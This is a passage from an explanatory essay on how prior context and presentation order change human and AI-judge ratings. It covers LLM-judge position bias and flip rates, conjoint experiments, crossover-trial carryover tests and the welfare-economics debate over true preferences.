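In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) applied this split to a small evaluator trained to predict human preferences from a language model's internal activity. On 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. The evaluator agreed with the human choice in 94.9% of pairs when the preferred response came first, but in only 19.2% when it came second. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirin always put the preferred response first and reported 95.2% accuracy.

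Shuffling the evaluator's training data did not prevent a preference for the first position, which was still large after two rounds of training, though it had disappeared after four. Shuffling the test pairs would have given an accuracy of 57.1%, the average for a single query. Adding up the content from both orders before picking a winner gives 64.7%, but this is a different procedure that uses two queries.

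The content part is half the difference between the two scores, so it is another average over the two orders and not necessarily a history-free judgment. Any pair of scores can be split this way, and the order part can differ from one pair of responses to the next. For instance, if the first response draws attention to a flaw in the second, this can affect both parts.

### How often current judges change their verdicts

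Ai and colleagues reported in September 2026 how eight models judged the chatbot answers with advertisements. The first column of results averages all six questions, with and without the "sponsored" label, and also counts changes between a tie and a choice. The other two columns leave out ties.

| Judge | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Preferred the first version overall, with label | Preferred the first version overall, without label |
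|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 | 24.4% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5% | 49% | 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 26.1% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.9% | 37% | 35% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 31.0% | 42% | 41% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 36.7% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 36.7% | 54% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.1% | 36% | 37% |

GPT-5.4 picked the first version about half the time, much like the human annotators. But when the order was swapped, even its verdicts on overall preference changed for 13% of pairs with the label and 23% without it. Some of these changes may be random variation between queries. The rest must come from favoring the first version in some pairs and the second in others, which cancels out in the average.

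The comparison is demanding because the two versions differ only in the advertisement. Feng and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the rate of changed verdicts depends heavily on the responses. Gemini-2.5-Pro changed its verdict for 7.2% of pairs when six different models had written the answers, and for 25.0% when one model had written them all. For GPT-5-Chat, the rates were 14.3% and 43.6%.

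Feng and colleagues also looked for cycles. Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs and, with each pair judged in both orders, 30 verdicts. They counted how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the similar answers, the average was 4.08. The verdict depended on order in 25.0% of pairs, an average of 3.75 out of 15, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from order rather than cycles among the answers. Cycles could still exist within a single order, because the count resolves each contradictory pair in whichever direction best fits a ranking.

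Judges seem to be inconsistent partly because they apply different standards to different pairs, which Feng and colleagues call *situational preference*. They had judges write a list of criteria once per question and use it for every pair. This reduced the rate of contradictory verdicts by 16.1% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking by 11.0%. Fixed criteria make the pairs' contexts more alike, which should also make cycles less likely.

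Repeated queries don't solve the problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, make each of 29 comparisons 50 times in shuffled order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, through a combination of order effects and random variation. A majority vote over 11 queries matched the vote over all 50 about 95% of the time, but the majority verdict under an even shuffle may not be the verdict that the judge would give in either fixed order.

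### Accuracy when verdicts flip

A *flip* is a change in a judge's preferred response when the order of the two responses is reversed. In October 2026, Shaik and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on pairs with and without flips, using 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with reference answers. The flip rate was 50% for Qwen3-1.7B, 32% for Qwen3-4B, 37% for Qwen3-8B and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the original order, the judges agreed with the reference on 60–69% of pairs without a flip and 47–51% of pairs with one.

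When a verdict flips, exactly one of the two verdicts agrees with the reference, so any judge's accuracies in the two orders must average 50% on these pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that reversing the order makes a judge less accurate. Accuracy in the original order could still have been far from 50% if a judge strongly preferred correct answers in one position. The actual figures suggest that neither order is a much better guide than the other when a verdict flips.

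Checking for flips doubles the number of queries. Shaik and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could partly predict flips from a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge, it assigned a higher risk to a random pair that flipped than to a random pair that didn't. These predictions could help researchers decide which pairs to query again, but they require access to the judge's internals.

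### Three ways to handle a flip

Researchers who have verdicts from both presentation orders can average them, count pairs whose verdict flips as ties, or discard those pairs. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 prompts and picks the answer to which it assigns the higher probability.

| Prompts | Probability of A when A is first | Probability of A when A is second | Average both orders | Call flips ties | Discard flips |
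|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 80% | 85% | A wins | A wins |
| 20 | 20% | 10% | 15% | B wins | B wins |
| 50 | 60% | 10% | 35% | tie | left out |
| Result | | | A gets 46% | A wins 30, B wins 20, 50 ties | A wins 60% of the remaining 50 |

Averaging puts B slightly ahead, while the other two rules put A ahead. More prompts of the same kinds would make each result more precise but would not bring the results closer together, because the rules estimate different quantities.

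The average of 46% is the probability that the judge picks A for a random prompt in a random order. It is below one half because, on the 50 prompts where the verdict flips, the judge favors B strongly in one order and A only weakly in the other. If the researcher recorded only the verdicts, each flip would count as half a win for A, and A would get 55%. "Averaging both orders" can therefore mean averaging the probabilities or averaging the verdicts, and the two can give different results.

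Counting a verdict that flips with the order as a tie gives an estimate of how often each system wins in both orders. This requires both verdicts for each prompt, so a researcher can't calculate it from a shuffle in which each prompt appears in only one order. These ties also don't mean that the judge considers the responses equally good. In the example, the judge clearly prefers B when B comes first.

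Discarding the prompts whose verdict changes with order gives an estimate of A's share of wins among the rest. In the example, this leaves out half of the prompts, and another judge would probably leave out different ones. Two judges' results for A and B could then differ partly because they cover different prompts.

The choice of rule also affects how accurate a judge appears to be. A judge typical of the small models on JudgeBench flips its verdict on 40% of pairs and is correct on 65% of the rest. Discarding flips gives an accuracy of 65%, while averaging the accuracy of the two verdicts gives 59%. If flips count as ties, the judge is right on 39% of pairs, wrong on 21% and undecided on 40%.

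## Choosing what to estimate

If raters' judgments depend on what they have just seen, a researcher has to decide which judgments to report. A plain average of judgments collected in shuffled order weights each history by how often the order scheme produces it, and the researcher may have chosen that scheme only because it was easy to program. The researcher can instead weight the histories to match those expected in use, report judgments made after one chosen history, keep only the rankings that hold after every history, or report f(*x*, *h*) itself.

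### Weighting the histories to match a target

Suppose the foundation will put the glossy concert hall plan (A) and the plain budgeted plan (B) on a website, where 80% of visitors will read A first. As before, A scores 6 when read first and 2 when read after B, and B always scores 5. An even shuffle gives A a mean of 4, but half of those ratings come from people who read B first, compared with a fifth of visitors on the website.

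Let q(*h* | *x*) be the share of readers who will meet item *x* after history *h*, and p(*h* | *x*) the share in the study. Multiplying each rating by q(*h* | *x*) / p(*h* | *x*) turns the study's average into the target's:

Σₕ p(*h* | *x*) × [q(*h* | *x*) / p(*h* | *x*)] × f(*x*, *h*) = Σₕ q(*h* | *x*) f(*x*, *h*).

| When raters read A | Share in the study | Share on the website | Weight | Score of A |
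|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 6 |
| After B | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 2 |

The weighted mean for A is 0.5 × 1.6 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, so A now ranks above B. The argument for weighting is that 5.2 is the average score website visitors would give if they judged as the raters did. Weighting is a numerical version of Greenwald's proposal that an experiment's context should resemble the one where the researcher will apply the result.

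Every history that occurs in the target must also occur in the study, because if p(*h* | *x*) is zero, there are no ratings to weight. The Latin square ABC, BCA, CAB, for example, produces no ratings of B from people who have read only C. Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. If scores vary equally in both positions, 100 ratings of A with these weights give about the same precision as 74 equally weighted ones. A researcher who knows the target in advance can avoid this loss by showing A first to 80% of the raters.

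*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) also separates the target from the experiment, in settings where people interfere with one another. It includes the distribution that defines an average effect in the causal question. For example, a study might treat different shares of people in different places to estimate the effect of a program that will reach 70% of people overall. The weights are again target probabilities divided by design probabilities.

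In *Rerandomization under Interference*, Yuan, Li and Li (2026) define their effect by an experiment that treats each person independently with the same probability, but they run one that redraws the assignment until the treated and untreated groups have similar background characteristics. Under mild conditions, redrawing can make the estimate more precise in large samples without changing the effect it estimates. A rating study could define its target by independent random orders, but redraw the orders until strict and generous raters were spread evenly across them.

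### The debate over conjoint experiments

Political scientists have argued about target distributions in *conjoint experiments*, where people choose between invented profiles, such as two candidates with randomly drawn ages, parties and policies. The usual summary is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes.

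De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) argue in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that researchers have paid too little attention to this averaging. Of the political science articles they reviewed from 2014 to 2018, 88% drew every attribute from a uniform distribution, which makes all profiles equally common. Under that distribution, two-thirds of Republican candidates are neutral or pro-choice on abortion, but only three of the 296 Republican legislators in the Congress they used for comparison were.

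De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of congressional candidates. With uniform profiles, being a woman lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. This near-zero average came largely from unrealistic profiles. When the profiles were weighted to resemble actual legislators, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

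The weights matter only if the two distributions differ and the attribute's effect depends on the other attributes. For presidential candidates, the effect of gender depended little on the other attributes, so the two averages were similar.

Even an average over a realistic distribution can be misread as the majority's preference. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction. Suppose candidates differ only in gender and experience. Three voters always pick the more experienced candidate and prefer a woman if experience is equal. Two voters always pick a man over a woman and use experience only to break ties. Against a random opponent, being a woman raises a candidate's chance by 25 points with each of the three voters and lowers it by 50 points with each of the two. The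 average effect is −5 points, although three of the five voters prefer a woman when experience is equal. The −5 correctly measures how being a woman affects a candidate's expected share of the vote.

In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2025) raise a more serious objection to relying on a target distribution. They argue that people consider only the few attributes on the screen in an experiment, but many more in real life. This can exaggerate an attribute's effect. Changes in which attributes stand out can also reverse an effect's sign or the ranking of attributes by importance. Fu and Li cite research in which voters punished corruption in a survey experiment but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor.

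The objection applies to histories too. Visitors to the foundation's website may have just talked to a neighbor or sat through a concert in the old hall, and showing the two plans in either order does not reproduce those experiences. So the study lacks some of the target's histories even if its shares of "A first" and "B first" match the target's exactly. Conjoint experiments usually avoid this issue by assumption. The standard analysis assumes no carryover from one choice to the next, as Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*.

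The target may also be uncertain. If 70% of visitors read A first, A's mean is 4.8 and B ranks higher, but at 80%, A ranks higher. A foundation that can't tell which percentage is closer to the truth can't name a winner, though it can report that the ranking changes at 75%.

### Fixing one reference history

A researcher can avoid weights by choosing one history and reporting only the judgments made after it. First answers are the usual choice, because every study with randomized order already contains some. A first answer, f(*x*, ∅), also doesn't depend on which other items are in the study, whereas Bob Dole's rating in a rotated list would depend on who else was on it. If a person's judgments after the chosen history are coherent, they produce a ranking, because they aren't mixed with judgments made after other histories, which could create a cycle.

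The reference history doesn't have to be empty. A foundation could have every reviewer read the same three sample proposals and then score a single application. This would teach all reviewers what a proper budget looks like without showing some of them stronger competing applications.

The main objection is that the choice of what people have seen before they answer needs justification. In their first answers, people favored the music dictionary with fewer entries and an intact cover, while those who saw both favored the larger one with the torn cover. Calling first answers "uncontaminated" doesn't justify giving them priority.

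Fixing the history also discards most of the data from a shuffle. With ten items, only one rating in ten is a first answer. Karwa and colleagues describe a much worse version of this problem in networks. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each person is treated, and the goal is to estimate how treatment affects people with no treated neighbors. Someone with ten neighbors has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being treated while none of the neighbors are. Under ordinary designs, the sample needed for such fixed comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of neighbors, whereas polynomial growth can be enough for averages over a distribution that matches the design. Karwa and colleagues recommend designing the experiment around the fixed condition, as a fresh-rater study does for first answers.

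### Letting a test choose

Researchers can let a test for order effects decide which answers to count. *What makes redistribution popular?* (Sun, 2026), registered in July 2026, takes this approach. Sun planned to ask 750 people whether they supported each of three redistribution policies, with orders from a cyclic Latin square. The third policy was identical to the second, except that its description also presented it as a response to job losses from AI. Sun will first run a joint test for order effects. If the test finds none, Sun will average each policy's support over the whole sample. Otherwise, Sun will count, for each policy, only the people who saw it first.

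This plan uses all the data when order appears harmless, and because Sun registered the rule, nobody can choose the more convenient result afterward. But it resembles the two-stage procedure for crossover trials, which gives too many false positives, as Peter Freeman showed in 1989.

Senn (2020) explains in *Testing Times* where the false positives come from. The carryover test compares patients who took A first with those who took B first, using their total results over both periods. If the test finds carryover, the researcher discards the second period and compares the two groups' first-period results.

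Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no carryover and no difference between the treatments. A test at the 5% level should find a false treatment effect in about 50 of them.

| Result of the carryover test | Trials | False treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant, so all data used | 901 | 43 |
| Significant, so only the first period used | 99 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 91 |

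When the procedure switched to first-period data, it found a false effect almost half the time, because the carryover test selects the studies in which first answers are least trustworthy. Suppose the group that rates A first happens to contain more generous raters. Its scores are higher in both periods, so the test indicates carryover. The researcher then compares generous raters' scores for A with stricter raters' scores for B, and A seems better. Using both periods would have canceled the difference in generosity, because everyone rated both items.

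If scores are equally variable in both periods, the correlation between the carryover comparison and the first-period comparison is √[(1 + ρ)/2], where ρ is the correlation between one person's two scores. Senn's simulation used ρ = 0.7, which gives a correlation of 0.92 between the comparisons. The formula doesn't include sample size, so recruiting more people doesn't reduce this correlation.

Senn's error rates don't apply directly to Sun's study, which has three items, yes-or-no answers and a different test. But the study's two stages are also connected. If the 250 people who see the first policy first happen to favor redistribution unusually strongly, their answers make an order effect look more likely, and the plan then relies on those same answers for that policy.

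The test can also miss a real effect. Suppose support for one policy is near 50% and differs by 5 points between first and later positions. A simple comparison of 250 first answers with 500 later ones would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time. When the test missed it, the average across all positions would still differ from the first-answer figure by more than 3 points.

The plan also has no single estimand. If order matters at all, a large enough study will detect the effect, and Sun will report first answers. In a smaller study, whether Sun reports an average over histories or a judgment after one history depends on chance. Sun could fix this by choosing one estimand in advance and reporting the other as a comparison.

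Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, argues that nobody should use the crossover procedure, but says researchers still do, more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. Senn thinks the case for ignoring carryover in a drug trial has to come from biology and pharmacology, not from a test that failed to find it. For ratings, the corresponding evidence would be knowledge of how long one item affects the next.

### Rankings that hold after every history

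Some economists rank one option above another only if people's choices agree in all circumstances. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) defines a *frame* as observable information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of a list can be a frame. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel say that a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if they never pick *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame.

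For ratings, the corresponding rule ranks A above B if f(A, *h*) > f(B, *h*) for every history *h*. This rule has the advantage of needing no weights, so two researchers with different order schemes must get the same result from it as long as both observe all the histories.

The resulting relation can't contain a cycle if the judgments after each history are coherent. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. Each ranking would have to hold after every history, so the judgments after any single history would form the same cycle, which contradicts coherence. By the same argument, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.

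This proof requires every pair to have the same histories. When Marta read one proposal and then chose between the other two, each pair had only its own history, so her choices could be unanimous and still form a cycle, as they did. Bernheim and Rangel rule out such cycles by assuming that the person also faces a choice among all three options. Whichever option Marta picks from the three, she picks it over one that supposedly always beats it.

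The main objection to the unanimous relation is that it often gives no answer. Marta's ranking is A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, depending on which of the three warm-up proposals she sees. No pair keeps the same order across all three rankings, so the unanimous relation ranks nothing. More data can only make this worse, because observing another history can remove a ranked pair from the relation but never add one.

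In three of the four Gallup polls, the more popular person's lower figure is above the other's higher figure, so the overall ranking is the same in either order. Gore, for example, got at least 66.7% in either position, and Clinton got at most 58.8%. These percentages come from different groups of people, though, so they don't show that any individual respondent would rank the two men the same way in both orders.

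A researcher could relax the rule and rank A above B if the judgments favor A after, say, at least 90% of the histories by weight, but this can allow cycles again. For example, a mixture of ten rankings can produce a ten-item cycle with 90% agreement at every step. If all pairs share the same mixture, only a threshold above (*n* − 1)/*n* rules out cycles of every length among *n* items. The relaxed rule also depends on the weights, so it loses the original rule's main advantage.

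Bernheim and Rangel's own remedy is to exclude choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This could work for a reviewer who misread a budget. If a history taught the reviewer something, excluding it is harder to justify. A proposal that shows Marta what a proper budget looks like isn't a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense, because that information is relevant to rationally assessing the next proposal.

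### People whose answers don't change

Even if the population as a whole has no history-free judgment, some members may give the same answer after every history in the study. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows how to estimate the preferences of these *consistent choosers* without observing anyone under both frames. Goldin and Reck assume that a choice reveals a preference if the person would make it under every frame. In the simplest case, they also assume that changing the frame never pushes two people in opposite directions.

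Troop and Lagnado's jurors illustrate the calculation. Of those who judged only the killing of the apprentice, 71% convicted, compared with 92% of those who had already judged the captain case. Suppose that seeing the captain case never turns a conviction into an acquittal. Then 71% of jurors would convict either way, 8% would acquit either way, and 21% would change their verdict. Among the consistent jurors, the share who would convict is

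71 / (71 + 8) ≈ 90%.

An even mixture of the two histories would have a conviction rate of 81.5%, which is about 8 points lower.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption about direction. If the captain case can push jurors either way, between 63% and 71% would convict in both conditions, and between 0% and 8% would acquit in both. Ignoring sampling error, between 90% and 100% of consistent jurors would then convict. This range is narrow because both groups convicted at high rates. With rates of 62% and 39%, as in the case of the patient with multiple sclerosis, the range would be 51% to 100%.

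But people who choose consistently may be unrepresentative. The 21% of jurors who change their verdict might have weaker views, or opposite ones. If each of them has an underlying preference, then anywhere from 71% to 92% of the population could favor conviction. Goldin and Reck therefore stress that describing the whole population requires knowing how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to the frame.

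Consistency also depends on which frames a study includes. A juror who convicts in both conditions might still acquit after judging an unrelated case of mercy killing. Someone who convicts every defendant without reading the case would also count as consistent.

### Keeping the history as an input

Reporting the full function f(*x*, *h*) loses the least information and doesn't require a researcher to choose among histories. Anyone with the function can calculate an average for any target, find the judgments after one reference history, or check for unanimity. Reporting it is especially practical for machine judges, because a researcher can save the exact text the judge received before each verdict.

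The difficulty is the number of histories. With *n* items in random order, item *x* can come after 0, 1, 2 or up to *n* − 1 others, in any order. The number of possible histories is

Σₖ (*n* − 1)! / (*n* − 1 − *k*)!, for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1.

For five items, this is 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65. The next table shows how quickly the number grows and how much it falls when we describe the history more simply.

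| What the researcher records | 3 items | 5 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier items in order | 5 | 65 | 986,410 |
| Earlier items and a yes-or-no answer to each | 13 | 633 | 306,323,443 |
| Only the previous item | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| The previous item and the current position | 5 | 17 | 82 |

A study of five items needs 3,600 raters to get about 30 ratings after each of the longest histories. With ten items, it needs about 109 million.

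In practice, a researcher has to assume that some summary of the history is enough. Karwa and colleagues organize the corresponding assumptions about networks into three steps, which also suit rating sequences. The researcher first decides which other people can affect someone's outcome, then how to summarize their treatments, and finally whether to restrict how the outcome depends on that summary. Ten neighbors can be treated or untreated in 1,024 combinations, but if only the number of treated neighbors matters, there are 11 cases.

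The German interviews suggest that the previous candidate matters most, but earlier candidates had some influence too, so a summary that records only the previous item may omit something important. A researcher could check this by comparing ratings of D after B-C-A with ratings of D after C-B-A. Both histories end in A, so a reliable difference would show that the order of the earlier items also matters. Finding no difference in a small sample would be weak evidence that the summary is sufficient, for the same reason that failing to detect carryover is weak evidence that there is none.

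Karwa and colleagues' third step shows when the choice of approach doesn't matter. If history adds the same amount to every item, the gap between A and B is the same after any reference history and under any weights the two items share, and the unanimous relation puts the same item ahead. Karwa and colleagues prove the equivalent result for treatments. If a person's own treatment doesn't interact with other people's, the direct effect is the same whatever distribution of treatments the researcher averages over.

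Even with a perfect estimate of f(*x*, *h*), someone still has to decide how to handle *h*. A foundation with one grant to award has to use the function to pick a single applicant. An AI company could give its reward model the rater's previous comparison as an extra input, but it would have to choose what to put there when training a chatbot. It might use a typical history, an empty one or an average over several, and each option gives a different estimand.

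### Is there a true preference underneath?

Economists disagree about whether these methods estimate something that exists. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize a common approach in behavioral welfare economics, which studies how to judge people's well-being when their choices are inconsistent. Economists who use this approach treat effects of context as errors and try to work out what a person would choose without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes each person has an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, whose choices are distorted by psychological errors, and that psychology does not support this assumption.

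One of their examples is a cafeteria where customers' choice between cake and fruit depends on how the food is displayed. They imagine a customer with ordinary human desires but faultless reasoning, who could still want whichever food is more prominent, because wanting it involves no mistake in logic or fact. So even faultless reasoning doesn't guarantee a preference independent of context.

Daniel Hausman replies in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct choices for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim accepts that people may construct their judgments when they need them, and would set aside only choices in which people misunderstand their options. On this view, welfare economists can respect people's choices without assuming that a single true preference produced them all.

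For ratings, the disagreement matters most when a history changes a score without causing any identifiable mistake. If Marta overlooked the concert hall's missing budget, a researcher can point it out and see whether she lowers her score. Both Hausman and Bernheim could call the earlier score mistaken without saying anything about an inner agent. But Marta read the village library's plan carefully both times she rated it, so there is no misunderstanding to correct in her scores of 7 and 5. Infante and colleagues' argument suggests that she might give both scores even with perfect attention and logic.

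Even if Marta has a true score for the library, reweighting may not find it, because the histories that are common in use may distort her judgment more than the rare ones. Whether or not she has one, reweighting can predict how website visitors will rate the plan on average, and first answers can predict how people will rate it when they see it alone.
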